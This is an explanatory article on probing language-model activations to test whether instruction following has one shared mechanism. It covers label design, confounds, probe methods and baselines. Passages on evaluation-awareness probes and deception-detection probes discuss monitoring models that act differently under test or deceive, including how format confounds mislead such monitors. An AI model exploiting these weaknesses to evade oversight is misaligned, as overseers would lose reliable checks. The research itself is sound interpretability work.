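# Using probes to test whether instruction following in language models has a shared internal mechanism

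## What it would mean for instruction following to have one mechanism

Instruction following is a language model's ability to produce text that meets the requirements in a prompt, in both content and form. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Current chat models can keep to a word limit, leave out a forbidden word, write formally, or answer in JSON, a text format for structured data. How they do this internally is an open question. A single part of the network might handle instructions of every kind, or each kind might have its own mechanism, in which case "instruction following" is a name for a collection of skills.

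If one component handles every kind of instruction, engineers could monitor it for signs that the model is about to fail on any instruction, and strengthen it once to improve how the model follows all of them. Otherwise, they need a separate detector and remedy for each kind. To find out, researchers train probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property from a frozen model's internal activations.

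### Where the idea of one mechanism comes from

A language model is first trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which is different from doing what the text asks. Given "Describe a fox as a JSON object", a model with only this training may well produce a list of similar exercises. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches the model to follow instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, defined it as finetuning on a collection of datasets described through instructions. They tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 datasets and tested it on types of task absent from the tuning. The tuned model did better than GPT-3, a larger model without such tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets.

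Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, added human preferences. They finetuned GPT-3 on example responses written by contractors, who then ranked the tuned model's outputs. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the first model to produce outputs that the second scored highly. The resulting InstructGPT models kept to explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3. They also followed instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare in the tuning data. The team took this as a sign that the models can "generalize the notion of 'following instructions.'"

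If tuning on some instructions improves performance on others, two explanations are possible. Tuning may build a single mechanism that all of them use. Alternatively, pretraining may already supply skills such as counting words and closing brackets, and tuning may only connect each skill to the phrases that request it. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so researchers look at the activations.

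### One prompt, two parts

In the prompt "Describe a fox as a JSON object", the request is the underlying task, describing a fox, and the constraint is a condition on the response, that it be a JSON object. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) built their experiments on this division in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, and the fox prompt fits a template from Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*. The division lets a researcher vary one part and hold the other fixed. "Describe a fox in four words" changes only the constraint, while "Describe a harbour as a JSON object" changes only the request. Constraints that differ only in their details belong to the same constraint type, such as JSON format, word count or word exclusion.

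Each response then receives an adherence label, 1 if it meets the constraint and 0 if it does not. A small JSON object with entries for fur and legs gets a 1, and the plain sentence "A fox is a small red animal" gets a 0. A well-formed JSON object that describes a badger also gets a 1 if the label covers only the constraint. Rocchetti and Ferrara criticize such labels for ignoring part of the prompt, and they judge a response against the whole prompt.

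Several studies take their constraints from IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It contains 541 prompts built from 25 kinds of "verifiable instruction", such as JSON format. A simple deterministic program can check whether a response complies with these instructions, without a human grader or a second language model. The program can still be wrong. For example, if the model prints a required closing sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold type defeat a plain text match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. The loose score repeats the check after stripping the asterisks, the first line or the last line. This can turn a real failure into a pass, for instance when deleting a line brings an overlong answer under its word limit. In a probing study, both kinds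 of mistake become errors in the training labels. IFEval also leaves out constraints that no simple program can check, such as "write with a funny tone", so results on it mostly concern formats, counts and keywords.

### What a probe reads

The model splits the fox prompt into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the models that Rocchetti and Ferrara probed, there are 32 layers and each vector has 4,096 numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token position as a residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. With e for the starting vector of token t, and a and m for the outputs of the two halves of a layer, the activation after layer L is

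h(L, t) = e(t) + a(1, t) + m(1, t) + … + a(L, t) + m(L, t).

The a terms come from attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. The m terms come from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Information that a layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so an activation can contain a lot of information that no later layer uses.

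Information in these models moves only forwards through the text. The activation at "fox" can't contain information about the constraint, because "JSON" comes later in the prompt, but the activation at "object" can. A few connector tokens follow the prompt and mark the start of the model's turn. The response comes next, followed by a token that ends it. A probe at a connector token has access only to the prompt, while a probe at the end token has access to both the prompt and the full response.

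A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b and leaves the language model untouched. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. When papers report an "instruction-following direction", they usually mean something of this kind.

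Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name "probe". They worked on image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. But a probe can do well even on a network that has learned nothing, so its accuracy needs a baseline. In the same paper, probes on layers with random weights reduced the error from 8% to 2% in a small network for handwritten digits. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the use of probes on text to two studies of word vectors from 2015.

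### Three things a probe may detect

Studies of instruction following train probes on labels that record quite different facts. For the fox prompt there are three candidates.

A probe can be trained to predict **which constraint the prompt contains**, such as "as a JSON object" or "in four words". A model that can follow both must represent the difference somewhere, so the probe's success is expected and doesn't show whether the model will comply.

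A probe can be trained to predict whether a model will follow an instruction. The researcher lets the model write its own response, checks whether it complied, and uses the result to label an activation from before the first word of the response. The probe can predict well just by detecting which constraint was given. If a model nearly always follows requests for JSON but often misses word counts, such a probe will do well on a mixture of the two.

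**Whether the text so far satisfies the constraint.** The researcher can test this with text the model didn't write, recording activations as the model reads it. A probe may detect only that the text looks like JSON, for example from a curly bracket, even if the model never compares the text with the prompt. To rule this out, the researcher has to pair the same text with some prompts that it satisfies and others that it violates.

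"So far" is also hard to define. A response that uses a forbidden word has already failed, but half a JSON object is not valid JSON even if the finished object will be, and a response that has reached exactly four words meets a four-word requirement only if it ends there. If the label comes from the finished response and the activation from the middle, the probe's score mixes what the text already shows with what is still to come. This distinction matters because Heo and colleagues disagree with Rocchetti and Ferrara about whether any signal of adherence exists before the response begins, and the former labelled the model's own responses while the latter supplied the responses.

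### Three hypotheses

Under the shared-component hypothesis, adherence to many constraint types depends on the same direction, attention head, neuron or set of weights. The fox prompt and a four-word prompt would need different skills, but in both, some common part would represent that there is a condition to meet or that the condition is met. Rocchetti and Ferrara set out to test a version of this hypothesis, in which the model represents constraint satisfaction separately from the skills that each constraint demands.

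Under the separate-circuitry hypothesis, no single part of the model is used to follow every kind of instruction. A circuit is a set of attention heads and MLP blocks that together produce some behaviour. One circuit would write JSON and another would count words, though similar constraint types may share pieces.

The selector hypothesis lies between them. It holds that a common early stage reads the constraint and switches on specialised machinery later in the model. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), the main source for this hypothesis, finds that a compact representation of the task forms right after the model has processed the instruction. It also finds that the representations of different tasks are linearly separable and act as "circuit selectors". *Weight Patching* (2026) reports a related result, that instruction-following tasks share a division of labour between heads and neurons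 but use partly different local components to carry it out.

Three kinds of experiment can distinguish these hypotheses. Transfer tests measure a probe's performance on a constraint type absent from its training data. Direction removal projects the activations so that they no longer vary along a chosen direction. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output.

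| Hypothesis | Transfer | Direction removal | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared component | An adherence probe trained on word count also works on JSON | Removing the direction found on word count also harms JSON adherence | An activation from a successful word-count run helps a failing JSON run |
| Separate circuitry | Near chance, except between similar constraint types | Harm stays within one constraint type and its close relatives | Copies help only within a constraint type |
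| Shared selector | Weak for adherence, though one early location reveals which constraint applies | Removing the whole early representation harms many types; removing a late direction harms one | An early copy from a word-count run makes the model limit its words instead of writing JSON |

Weak transfer of adherence probes is consistent with two rows of the table. A selector may write to the same location for every constraint type but write a different vector for each, and there is no reason to expect a linear probe trained on some of those vectors to work on the rest. Failure to transfer is therefore evidence against a common direction, but it doesn't rule out a common stage. Patching at early positions is a more informative test of whether there is a common stage.

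The hypotheses are also less simple than their names suggest. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and found 17 components common to all of them, 14 of which were MLP blocks. The paper tentatively interprets these shared components as containing general-purpose machinery. Almost anything a model writes may depend on such machinery, so finding it in both a JSON circuit and a word-count circuit would not make it a mechanism for following instructions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) raises the opposite difficulty. It tested 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models, and found that circuits found on one variant often failed on another, though the arithmetic variants gave no sign of separate mechanisms. A single constraint type may therefore involve several mechanisms,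 and "one circuit per constraint type" may be too coarse.

### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that a probe can decode adherence from the activations. Supporting this claim requires a probe that succeeds on examples held out from training, and a baseline to compare it with, such as the same probe trained on arbitrary labels.

Probes can decode information that a model does not use, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the judgement. Probes still recovered tense with about 78% to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did about as well on encoders trained on sentences in mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word vectors used to start training. When those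 vectors were random instead, accuracy dropped to between 60% and 63%. These were small encoders of an older design, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in a chat model.

A stronger claim is that the model encodes adherence in the same way across constraint types. Supporting it requires showing that a probe transfers to constraint types it wasn't trained on, and checking that the transfer isn't explained by something trivial, such as response length. Good accuracy from a general probe, trained on data pooled from all types, is not enough, because a probe with 4,096 weights can combine a direction that works for JSON with another that works for word count.

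To claim that the model uses the encoding, researchers have to change the encoding and measure the effect on the model's output. They can add a steering vector, which pushes activations along a chosen direction during generation, or patch in activations from another run. Belinkov describes an early success in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations, which improved the model's performance on sentences that test verb agreement. Interventions also need controls. *Test, then Route* (2026) cites work in which a search for the best subspace to swap between runs found subspaces that passed the test even in models with random weights. It adds that a direction can steer the output without being a separable mechanism.

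The strongest claim is that the model cannot follow instructions without the component. A model may use a direction and still follow instructions after it is removed, because another route carries the same information. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations, and found that removing properties that probes could detect accurately did not reliably cause a large loss in the model's own performance. The equivalent experiment for instruction following is to remove the candidate component, let the model write, and count how many responses still meet their constraints. A drop in another probe's accuracy would show only that the two probes relied on overlapping information. The damage must also be specific to instruction following, so adherence should fall across constraint types more than it does after a random removal of the same size,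 while the model can still do the underlying task, such as describing a fox.

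## Building the data: labels, responses and token positions

A probe learns whatever separates the examples labelled 1 from those labelled 0, and adherence to the instruction is rarely the only difference between them. What researchers can conclude from a probe therefore depends heavily on which prompts they write, whose responses they label, and which token's activation they record.

### Crossing requests with constraint types

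If a researcher's JSON prompts all ask about animals and the word-count prompts all ask about places, a probe trained to distinguish the two constraint types can succeed by detecting animals. A crossed design prevents this by combining every request with every constraint type. For example, a request about a fox and a request about a harbour would each appear once with a JSON constraint and once with a four-word constraint. The request then carries no information about the constraint. Heo and colleagues used such a design, with the same 100 requests for every constraint type.

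Crossing constraints with requests also makes transfer results easier to interpret. If a probe trained on JSON prompts about animals fails on word-count prompts about places, either the new constraint or the new subject could be responsible. When every constraint is paired with every request, the researcher can change the constraint while keeping the requests fixed, or the reverse.

A probe trained on uncrossed data can detect a prompt's layout instead of its purpose. This can happen with probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually trained these probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user chats, which differ in layout as well as purpose because benchmark questions tend to follow rigid templates such as multiple choice. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) crossed purpose with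 layout, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Two of the four cells held the usual benchmark questions and user chats. The third held user chats that another model had rewritten in benchmark layouts, and the fourth held opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which look like conversation. A probe trained only on the first two cells classified 94.5% of the rewritten chats as tests, and none of the dialogue items. After training on all four cells, the probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten chats and classified every dialogue item as a test.

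The first probe clearly tracked layout. It is less certain that the second tracked purpose, because the text in each cell came from a different source or had gone through a different process, so the probe may have learned to recognise each of the four kinds of text separately. A better grid would use the same source material for all four cells.

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) comes closer to this in models that act on images and instructions. It uses 256 scenes, each with several objects and one instruction per object, so any change in a scene's representation must come from the instruction. The probe predicts which image patches show the target. A patch showing a cup is a target under one instruction and a non-target under another. On average, an instruction has about 7 target patches, 7 showing other objects and 66 showing background. A probe that always predicted "not the target"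 would be right on 73 of those 80, so only the patches showing objects test whether the instruction matters.

The same problem arises with adherence labels, and crossing requests with constraints doesn't remove it. Suppose 100 requests are each used in two prompts, one asking for JSON and one setting a word count, and the model succeeds on 90 of the JSON prompts and 30 of the word-count prompts. A probe that always predicts success is right 120 times out of 200, or 60%. A probe that detects only the constraint type can predict success for JSON and failure for word count, which is right 90 + 70 = 160 times, or 80%. That is 20 points higher, without any information about individual responses. Success rates can differ this much in practice. In Heo and colleagues' data, they ranged from 14% to 100% depending on the constraint type. Researchers can deal with this by scoring the probe within each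 constraint type, or by comparing it with a baseline that uses only the constraint type.

### Own responses and supplied responses

When the labels describe the model's own responses, the activations come from the same process that led to each success or failure. However, the number of examples of each kind then depends on how often the model succeeds. If it succeeds 90% of the time, a probe can reach 90% accuracy by always predicting success, without learning anything from the activations.

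*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) shows how much this imbalance can contribute to a good score. It trained probes to predict which ingredients a model would avoid for a given dish, with labels taken from what the model generated. On 100 dishes held out from training, the best probe was right 83.8% of the time, only 6.4 points better than the 77.4% from guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. Asking the model which ingredients it would use predicted its behaviour better than any probe, at 87.8%.

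Discarding some of the successes balances the classes, but failures are still concentrated in difficult prompts. A model may nearly always succeed when asked for three words and rarely succeed when asked for exactly 140 characters, so a probe can predict failure by detecting a large number in the prompt. One remedy is to sample several responses to each prompt and keep only the prompts that produced both successes and failures. This removes differences in difficulty between the two classes, but it also discards the easiest and hardest prompts.

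If researchers supply the responses instead of having the model generate them, they can make the classes exactly equal. The model then only reads each response in a single forward pass (one run through the network). Rocchetti and Ferrara swapped responses between prompts, so that a correct 20-word sentence also served as a failed answer to a prompt that asked for five words. Both classes therefore contained fluent text, and a probe couldn't succeed by detecting broken sentences.

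Equal classes aren't enough if the text alone gives away the label, as it does when only the compliant responses look like JSON. Swapping within the constraint type doesn't help here, because a valid JSON object about any subject meets the constraint "as a JSON object". The researcher has to add prompts that a JSON object violates, such as "in plain prose". Word counts are easier, since a text of one length violates a request for any other:

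| Text that the model reads | Label after "Describe a fox in four words" | Label after "Describe a fox in seven words" |
|---|---|---|
| Small, red, clever hunter | 1 | 0 |
| A fox is a small red animal | 0 | 1 |

Each prompt and each text appears once with each label, so a probe has to use the relation between them. A linear probe can't work out that relation by itself. Suppose the activation at the end of the response merely stores the two pieces of information side by side, as a sum of one vector for the prompt, u, and one for the text, v. Then the two compliant cells add up to

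(u₄ + v₄) + (u₇ + v₇),

and the two failures add up to

(u₇ + v₄) + (u₄ + v₇),

which is the same vector. A linear probe's average score must therefore be the same for compliant and failing cells, and no threshold can put all four on the right side. The best it can do is three out of four. If a linear probe gets nearly everything right on data like this, the model's own layers must already have combined the prompt with the text.

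That combination may reflect the probability of the response rather than a check of the constraint. A tuned model assigns higher probability to compliant text, so a response that ignores the prompt will often have low probability. A probe might detect a signal of this low probability, which could look similar for JSON, word count and tone, and so be mistaken for a shared adherence signal. Researchers can test for this by measuring how well the model's probability for each response predicts the label on its own.

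Supplied responses test whether a model can recognise adherence, not whether it can produce it. A model may detect that a sentence has four words after reading it and still be unable to plan a four-word sentence. According to Papernotes' summary of *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, probes trained on supplied text are robust on a model's own writing when the behaviour is visible in the text, but much less so when it depends on intent, as deception does. Such probes may therefore work better for detecting valid JSON than for detecting a plan to write JSON before the first bracket appears, when nothing in the text shows it.

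### What a probe can detect at each token

Because information moves only forwards through the text, the activation at layer L and position t has the form

h(L, t) = F(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ),

where x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far and F stands for everything the model computes up to that layer. Nothing after position t appears in the formula. This has a strict consequence for supplied responses.

Suppose a researcher runs the model on the prompt "Describe a fox in four words" twice, once with each of the two responses in the table, and records the activation at the last connector token, just before the response begins. The two inputs are identical up to that token, so the activations are identical too, and a probe must make the same prediction in both runs. If it gives a 0.7 probability that the response will comply, it is right about "Small, red, clever hunter" and wrong about "A fox is a small red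 animal". If it gives 0.3, it is wrong about the first and right about the second, so its accuracy is 50% either way.

Nothing in this argument depends on the probe being linear, on the layer, or on how capable the model is. If a fraction q of the responses paired with a prompt comply, the best possible strategy is to guess the more common outcome, which is right with probability

max(q, 1 − q).

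The ceiling for the whole dataset is the average of this quantity over its examples. When every prompt has equal numbers of compliant and non-compliant responses, q is always ½, and no probe at any prompt position can exceed 50% accuracy.

This changes the meaning of one of Rocchetti and Ferrara's main results. In all three of their models, probe accuracy stayed near 50% at the connector tokens and rose sharply once the response began. They conclude that the models do little planning before they write. But half of their dataset is compliant and half is not, and for each prompt they drew the failures from correct answers to other prompts. If the balance holds within each prompt, accuracy at the connectors has to be about 50% even for a model that plans its whole answer in advance, because the label describes a text that someone else chose, not the answer the model was going to write. The near-50%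 accuracy at the connectors is therefore not evidence against planning.

The same argument provides a check on the data. If a probe at a prompt position reliably beats 50% on supplied responses, the pairing must be uneven, with some prompts getting more compliant responses than others. Scores slightly below 50% can result from splitting the data at random. Suppose a prompt has five compliant and five non-compliant responses, and the split puts four compliant and three non-compliant ones into the training set. The probe learns to associate that prompt with success, but two of the three test examples are failures. Keeping all the responses to a prompt on the same side of the split avoids this.

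The 50% ceiling doesn't apply to the model's own responses, because its state at the end of the prompt influences what it writes next. If the model always chooses its most probable token, the prompt determines the response and therefore the label, so perfect prediction is possible in principle. If it samples, the ceiling depends on how consistently it succeeds or fails on each prompt. For a prompt on which it succeeds 70% of the time, the best possible probe is right 70% of the time. Studying planning therefore requires the model's own responses and a comparison with what can be predicted from the prompt's wording alone.

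Once the response begins, a probe has access to more of the text at each token. Its accuracy can therefore rise over the course of a response even if what the model is doing has not changed. Positions are also hard to compare across constraint types, because the halfway point is two words into a four-word answer but several paragraphs into a news article.

Some researchers avoid choosing a token and average the activations over the whole response. This average gives most weight to whatever fills most of the text, which may be formatting or explanation. A small experiment posted on a forum in 2026 illustrates how much the choice of tokens to average can matter. Probes trained to detect deception in role-play dialogues were tested on 912 existing multiple-choice answers, some deliberately wrong, which Llama 3.2 3B Instruct read but did not generate. The measure was AUROC, the probability that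 a probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one, with 0.5 for guessing. Replacing each answer with a fixed sentence that stated the same choice raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 for the average over the whole response, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 for the average over only the last four tokens. The experiment used one model, one template and a separate probe for each way of averaging, so it doesn't identify the cause.

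### Format, length, topic and competence

Even in a balanced dataset, other differences can coincide with the label. Format is a common one, especially when each class comes from its own dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently: deduction, which applies a rule; induction, which generalises from cases; and abduction, which looks for the best explanation. They took 250 deduction questions from LogiQA 2.0, 250 induction questions from ARC-Challenge and 250 abduction questions from αNLI. They recorded the activation at the last token of the input and trained a probe at each layer to classify the kind of reasoning. The probe at layer 32 of 40 reached 100% accuracy in cross-validation.

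A probe trained to identify the benchmark also reached 100%, because the two sets of labels were identical. The team then fitted a regression that predicted the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted this prediction from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they concluded that format explained all of the original result.

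The drop is weaker evidence than it looks. Since benchmark and reasoning type are the same label, subtracting the average activation for each benchmark also subtracts the average for each type of reasoning. A linear probe would then find almost no difference between deduction and induction, even if the model did represent them differently. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal. They leave the more informative test, removing only option count and length, to future work.

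Their other checks gave mixed results. With only the two four-option benchmarks, the probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. They report 33.3% accuracy from the number of options alone, which looks like an error. The number of options identifies every αNLI question and leaves an even guess between the other two benchmarks, so accuracy should be about 67%. The model's written reasoning matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, only a little above chance. Adding a vector meant to change the type of reasoning corrected 40% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random vectors of the same size. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.286), and the test used at most 15 questions.

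The study does show that a perfect score from such a design could reflect a representation of the benchmark rather than of reasoning. The same problem applies to instruction following. Rocchetti and Ferrara, for example, took their sentiment texts from film and product reviews and their topic texts from news. If a probe trained on one set fails on the other, the cause may be the change of source rather than the change of constraint. The cleanest remedy is to build the examples for all constraint types from the same source material.

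A **minimal pair** is two prompts or two responses that differ only in the property of interest, which controls for format and topic together. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task in a similar style and length, but one presents it as a user's request for help and the other as a test. Topic and length therefore can't explain what the probe finds, but the test versions may mention a benchmark explicitly, so the probe could still be detecting a few characteristic words.

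To check whether a probe depends on particular wording, a researcher would write the JSON constraint in several ways, such as "as a JSON object", "using JSON" and "in the format that JSON parsers accept", then train the probe on some wordings and test it on the others. A probe that depends on one phrase will fail on the new wordings.

To study adherence, the pairs also have to differ in whether the response complies. For a prompt that forbids the word "house", one response could say "I live in a tiny house" and the other "I live in a tiny flat". Pairs that differ in whether a constraint is present only show whether the model registers it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) trained probes to distinguish prompts with an active constraint from prompts without it. The probes reached 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. Yet an activation's position along the probe's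 direction correlated only weakly with how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to a tempting shortcut (rank correlations of 0.125 and 0.224).

Researchers need to control for length because failures often have a typical length. A response that misses a word limit is usually too long, and a broken JSON object may have stopped early. One way to match the two classes is by sampling. In Devbunova's data, the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the user chats a median of 113, so Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 ranges and drew the same number of chats from each, which left 1,076 prompts per class. When the constraint itself concerns length, this matching would seem to remove the difference under study. Pairing each text with both prompts, as in the fox table, solves the problem because every length then appears equally often as a success and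 as a failure.

**Competence** is a property of the model, so matching texts can't control for it. If a model can't count characters, a probe may find no adherence signal for character counts because the model has no such skill to represent. A researcher who compared this with a strong signal for JSON might wrongly conclude that the model uses separate circuitry for the two constraint types.

*Patches of Nonlinearity* checks the models' competence before analysing their representations. It measures how often a model gives exactly the right answer, and how often it gives the right kind of answer, even if wrong. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, for instance, "Lyon" would fail the first measure but could pass the second. Most of the models scored above 50% on the second measure for most tasks. The distinction is useful for instruction following because a model can recognise what a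 constraint requires but be unable to meet it.

However, half is a low bar, and an average can hide a constraint type that the model never satisfies. It is safer to report the success rate for each type and exclude from the comparison any type on which the model almost always fails. If the probe is trained on the model's own responses, the comparison must also exclude types on which the model almost always succeeds, since they provide too few failures for training.

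## Training a probe and checking what its accuracy shows

Researchers usually find a probe's direction by one of three methods, which can give different directions and different accuracies on the same data.

### Three ways to find a direction

The most common method is logistic regression, which fits the linear probe pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b) to the labelled activations hᵢ by choosing the w and b that minimise

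−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the adherence label. The sum is large when the probe confidently predicts wrong labels. The last term penalises large weights, with a strength λ that the researcher sets. Some restraint is necessary, because a probe with 4,096 weights and an offset can usually fit any labels whatever on up to 4,097 training activations.

The difference-in-means method averages the activations of compliant responses (μ₁) and of failures (μ₀), and subtracts:

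d = μ₁ − μ₀.

The probe classifies a new activation by whether it lies nearer to μ₁ or μ₀ along d. The covariance-corrected version is

c = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where S is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together among examples with the same label. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed both versions under the name "mass-mean probing".

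An example with two numbers shows what the correction does. Let s be 1 for compliant responses and −1 for failures, and let each activation be

h = (s + n + e, n/10),

where n is something irrelevant, such as the formality of the text, with a standard deviation of 3, and e is noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Only the first number differs on average between the classes, so d is (2, 0). A probe along d picks up n as well as s, and is right about 63% of the time if n and e follow a bell curve. The corrected direction is proportional to (1, −10). It uses the second number to cancel n, and its accuracy is about 98%.

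For steering, d can work better than the corrected direction. Adding d to a failing activation moves it to where the compliant ones lie. A step of the same length along the corrected direction changes the first number by only 0.2 and the second by −2. The second number has a standard deviation of 0.3, so this step moves it more than six standard deviations from its usual value, and later layers may respond unpredictably.

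A probe's weights can be used to read a property from activations, but they need not match how activations change when the property changes. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives an estimate of that change, known as the probe's activation pattern. For the corrected direction S⁻¹d, the pattern is S S⁻¹d = d. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that part of the gap between a probe's predicted effect and an intervention's actual effect comes from the difference between this pattern and the edit applied. However, d is only a difference between averages. If the compliant responses in the data are also shorter, d includes length, and the model may not use any of it.

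In experiments on true and false statements, Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, but the mass-mean directions had more causal influence on the model's output. The clearest example from instruction following is *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026). Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues gave models two contradictory constraints, one in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, and one in the user's message. They then trained probes to predict which constraint the response would follow.

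On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes) was 0.81 for the difference-in-means probe, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the corrected probe. The probes' directions were only weakly aligned. On a scale from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for parallel ones, similarity averaged 0.022 across layers between the difference-in-means and corrected directions, and 0.296 between the logistic regression and corrected directions.

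The team then tried to make the model obey the system prompt on four of the conflicts. Without steering, it obeyed in 13.2% of its responses, excluding broken text. Adding the corrected direction, which best separated the two outcomes on these conflicts, raised this only to 15.6% and introduced refusals and repetition. Adding the average of four logistic-regression probes, one per conflict, raised it to 53.0%. The experiment shows that accuracy is a poor guide to steering, but it doesn't show that the plain difference in means, d, would have done better, because the team did not steer with it. The experiment also covers only one model, and even the best direction had almost no effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and order.

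### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe's high accuracy may reflect what it learned from its training labels more than what the model represents. For example, if an activation only identifies the current word, a flexible probe can memorise that "fox" is a noun and "describe" is a verb. It can then label parts of speech even if the model has no representation of grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity to memorise. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and 45 part-of-speech tags. To build a control task, they drew a random tag for every distinct word, with each tag as frequent as in the real data. Every occurrence of a word then received that word's tag, whatever the context, so "fox" might be an adverb throughout. They trained the same kind of probe on these labels and computed

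selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels.

The random tags have no connection to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang also built a control for a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. In that control, each distinct word always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

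| Task and probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the multilayer probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but 21.5 points less selective. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units recovered more than half of the lost selectivity while barely reducing accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably help. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, correctly predicting 71.2% of the arbitrary tags.

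A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may therefore have been more accurate on the first layer only because word identity is easier to read there.

In most instruction-following datasets, success rates differ so much between constraint types that a probe could exploit the type, so the control has to preserve those differences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar problem with position. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed, which happens more often for activations from early positions. One of its controls shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, so a control probe can learn each position's success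 rate but nothing about individual activations. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

A study of adherence could similarly shuffle labels within each constraint type. If a control probe reaches 80% accuracy just by detecting the constraint type, a real probe with 85% accuracy has a selectivity of 5 points, although it is 35 points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

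A control task measures memorisation only if the memorised items recur in the test set. If each request gets a random label and the test uses new requests, the control probe can't do better than chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across whole sequences when probing small models trained on algorithmic tasks. On a task with two equally common labels, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%. Chance accuracy on such a control helps rule out leakage between training and test data, but it is weak evidence of how flexible the probe is.

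### Untrained models as baselines

Another baseline keeps the probe and the labels but replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. A random network still passes on information about its input. If a probe on random weights can identify compliant JSON, the curly brackets in the text are probably enough to identify it, and the same score on the trained model is not evidence of a learned adherence signal.

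The result depends on which weights the researcher randomises. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and left the layers above them untrained. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% on the trained second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) randomised every weight in GPT-2. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 38.8% with a linear probe and from 94.0% to 47.9% with a multilayer probe. Both probes still did far better than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag.

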